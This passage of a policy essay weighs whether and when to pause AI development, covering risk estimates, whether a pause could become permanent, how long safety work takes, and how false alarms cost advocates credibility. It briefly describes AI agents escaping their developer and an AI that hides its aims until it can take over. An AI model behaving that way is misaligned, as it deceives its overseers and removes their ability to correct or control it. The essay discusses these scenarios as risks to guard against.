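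She also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would very probably start again. She compares those who fear it would stop forever to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as good as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Her case assumes that a catastrophe would be permanent, that a delay would be temporary, and that advocates can improve the odds by acting now. The second assumption is not quite true even if development restarts on time, because people die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year, and Dario Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would otherwise prevent half of all deaths, a needless one-year pause would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Someone who cares only about people alive today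 should still accept that pause if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. For a ten-year pause, the threshold is nearly 4 points.

Whether a pause can achieve that depends on how large the risk is. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. On his estimate, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed a tenth of the danger. If the total risk is 2%, no ten-year pause could be worthwhile unless we also count future generations.

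### Is the danger close?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. AI does not have the robots to keep itself running without people, so an AI that wanted to survive would have no reason to kill them. He also rules out a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, because each new model has needed so much more computing power than the last. The only realistic threats he sees, neither of which he thinks is likely, are a hack that convinces the great powers they are at war with each other and people using AI to make biological weapons. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

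The point about robots works against an AI that plans to outlive humanity, but not against one that doesn't plan that far ahead. Later events have undermined the point about computing power. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic came out the same month. Amodei had already written in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that escaped from OpenAI could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still fall far short of extinction, so Decker could share this worry and keep his figure of three years.

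Even three years may leave little time to spare. Earlier in 2026, Grace argued in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that nobody can stop AI at the moment it becomes dangerous, because a pause takes time to arrange. One reader expected governments to negotiate, fail, negotiate again and then agree to a pause that starts two years later. If so, campaigners who accept Decker's forecast have about a year to win the argument. Another reader thought Washington could order American companies to stop almost at once and settle the details afterwards, but that bringing in China would take longer.

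### Would AI development start again?

Some people who take the danger seriously are more afraid that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and an enormous rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a period when funding is scarce. wolajacy believes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

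But this account points to a long delay more than a permanent one. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls to about a thirtieth of today's level in ten years and a thousandth in twenty. Much smaller companies could then afford projects that now require the largest companies in the world.

A political ban could last longer than a slump. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, which governments may never lift unless the bans become impossible to enforce. But cloning a person would make hardly anyone rich, while OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn more than $100 billion a year. One of Grace's readers suggested nuclear power, a better comparison because it is valuable. The reader thinks a regulator whose only job is to prevent harm has no reason ever to allow anything.

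Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, and others, such as France and China, kept building reactors. Similar rivalry would push countries to restart AI development. A worldwide treaty would suppress that rivalry, so the pause most likely to prevent a catastrophe is also the most likely to last too long. That pause might still erode because, as Carlsmith points out, research on algorithms is hard to monitor, and better algorithms make any chips outside the agreement more powerful.

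Decker also argues that a pause lasting until AI safety is solved would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that AI is safe. Yet he ends his post by observing that people communicate well without being able to prove that they understand each other. By the same standard, a pause could end once AI was safe enough, provided lawmakers defined "safe enough" beforehand.

A rough calculation shows how much a permanent halt matters. Give a future in which superintelligence goes well a value of 1, and extinction a value of 0. Suppose a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, and ignore the ordinary costs of delay. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance that AI development never restarts is below these figures:

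| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | If a future without superintelligence is worth 0 | If it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% |

For example, at a 50% risk, going ahead is worth 0.5. A pause is worth 0.75 if development restarts and 0 if it never does, so the two options are equal when the chance of never restarting is one in three. Grace calls that chance low but doesn't give a number. If she means 10%, pausing is clearly right at Irving's level of risk, but wrong at a 5% risk, even for someone who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth half as much as one with it. So she and wolajacy could agree on how likely a restart is and still disagree on whether to pause.

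### When an early policy backfires

Advocates also have to improve the odds, and a badly chosen halt could worsen them. Decker shares Scott Alexander's fear that the most careful companies would waste their lead over riskier rivals if they stopped now. That objection applies less to a law that binds all the companies, or to Irving's proposal that a company stop but resume if others don't follow.

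In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development but wants it to slow down. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe they couldn't. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he wrote in September that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce them.

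Lifland, answering for the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause immediately, partly to show China that America is serious. He also doubts that some kinds of slowing achieve much, because his group's model suggests that delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

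They disagree mostly about how long safety work takes. If one or two years are enough, America can slow down alone without losing its lead, and a longer halt adds danger. If the work takes ten years, Amodei's slowdown would end long before the work was finished. Amodei has a commercial interest in the shorter estimate, but neither man can prove that his estimate is right.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but worries that an international system to do this would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up ground to authoritarian governments. A clumsy attempt could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Concentrated power could last as long as any ban, so this mistake isn't obviously reversible. Reece (2026) quotes a writer at the technology newsletter Stratechery who found the idea of a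 global regulator for intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice", since living freely matters as well as surviving. Reece wasn't sure he agreed.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* opposes Grace's view that bad rules mostly cause delay. It tells very short stories in which regulation makes extinction more likely, and its writer strongly expects several of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. As illustrations, the stories show that such harm is conceivable, but not how common it would be.

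Toby Ord's Forethought essay gives the example of America's controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The controls could leave China short of computing power if transformative AI arrives in 2028. But if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may well have helped it get ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. Repealing the controls in 2030 would not close the factories China had built by then, so even a policy that is easy to repeal can have irreversible effects.

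Ord does not say that the controls have already failed. Amodei, who expects powerful AI soon, wants America to keep them, which is consistent with Ord's point.

### A false warning costs the next warning

Grace compares good and bad policies, but the Washington group can only warn people and ask for a policy. Unlike an unnecessary law from Congress, which would delay medicines and reduce incomes, an unnecessary warning would make people less likely to believe the group's next one.

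That loss would be small if the next warning concerned something minor. But in 2040 the group might need what it lost in order to prevent the same catastrophe it warned about in 2027. The huge harm that makes Grace's comparison lopsided would then be on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

Suppose an alarm in 2027 would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI comes early, and an alarm in 2040 would lower it by the same amount if AI comes late and the group still has its credibility. If a false alarm in 2027 permanently destroys 60% of that credibility, the later alarm loses 1.2 of its 2 points. With a 30% chance that AI comes early, the 2027 alarm gains an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points and loses an average of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, so raising it is a mistake. This is true whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone, because the number of deaths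 scales the gain and the loss equally.

The size of the catastrophe matters much more for the law itself than for the warning. If a needless halt does a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe, a halt that cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points prevents six times as much expected harm as it causes. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the halt would prevent sixty times as much harm as it causes, but the case for the warning would be unchanged.

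Grace rejects the idea that advocates have a limited stock of "pausing credit" that a successful alarm would use up. She argues that if governments paused AI once, they would have the machinery to do it again, and people who now feel powerless would have seen that they can control a technology. Her readers argued over whether COVID-19 supports this. One thought that opponents of lockdowns have had years to organise since then. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas hardly anyone would notice a pause in AI research. A third thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

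None of that helps a group whose alarm Congress ignores, because it gets the blame but not the machinery. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a failed campaign for a pause, followed by the release of GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 without disaster. In that scenario, people would ridicule the idea of a pause, and nobody could propose one when a dangerous AI later appeared. Part of this came true after the 2023 pause letter, but the idea had recovered by September 2026. New evidence of danger helped it recover, and such evidence may not arrive in time if AI comes late.

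In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published that January, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash had been inevitable. Amodei sells AI and had his own reasons to dislike those demands, but any backlash did not stop him from proposing a slowdown himself eight months later.

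Grace's asymmetry still partly applies to the warning if the group's credibility will matter less in 2040 than in 2027. It might matter less because the danger is by then so obvious that Congress acts without trusting any advocate, or because other people with intact reputations can give the warning.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to severe harm.

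An entrenched measure can do more damage than a temporary delay. If Congress passes a weak AI law in 2027, members may consider the subject closed, and officials may spend years enforcing rules that don't address the main danger. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for a similar reason. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares the task to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

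But his argument is about research time. A chip register begun in 2023 would have been useful by 2026 even if researchers had learned nothing from the models of 2023. The dilemma is also less severe for measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and outside testing, because they shorten the wait for it. A conditional pause lets legislators agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to trigger it.

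These measures work only if some warning comes before the disaster. Small escapes and failed tests may provide it. But a capable AI that was hiding its aims would have reason to behave well until it could take over, so the takeover might be the first conclusive evidence of the danger. Legislators who insist on such proof before acting are therefore, in effect, deciding not to act on that danger.

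### Beliefs that decide the question

| What people disagree about | Acting too late is worse if | Acting too early is worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A catastrophe could come within a few years, and a halt would make it much less likely | The danger is many years away, or the total risk is only a few per cent |
| Reversibility | Development would restart after a pause | A ban would become permanent, or leave lasting power in the wrong hands |
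| Time needed for safety | Researchers need more years than the companies will otherwise give them | A short slowdown is enough, and a longer one would give up the lead |
| Recovery of credibility | Congress forgives a false alarm, or other people can give the next one | Congress never forgives, and the group's next warning is essential |

The first three rows concern the law and the last concerns the warning, so a person can answer the two questions differently. Someone who gives early AI a 30% chance might agree with Grace that Congress should halt AI in 2027, but still want the Washington group to stay quiet because they expect Congress to ignore the warning and never forget it. A legislator with the same forecast and no reputation for warnings to protect should vote for the halt.
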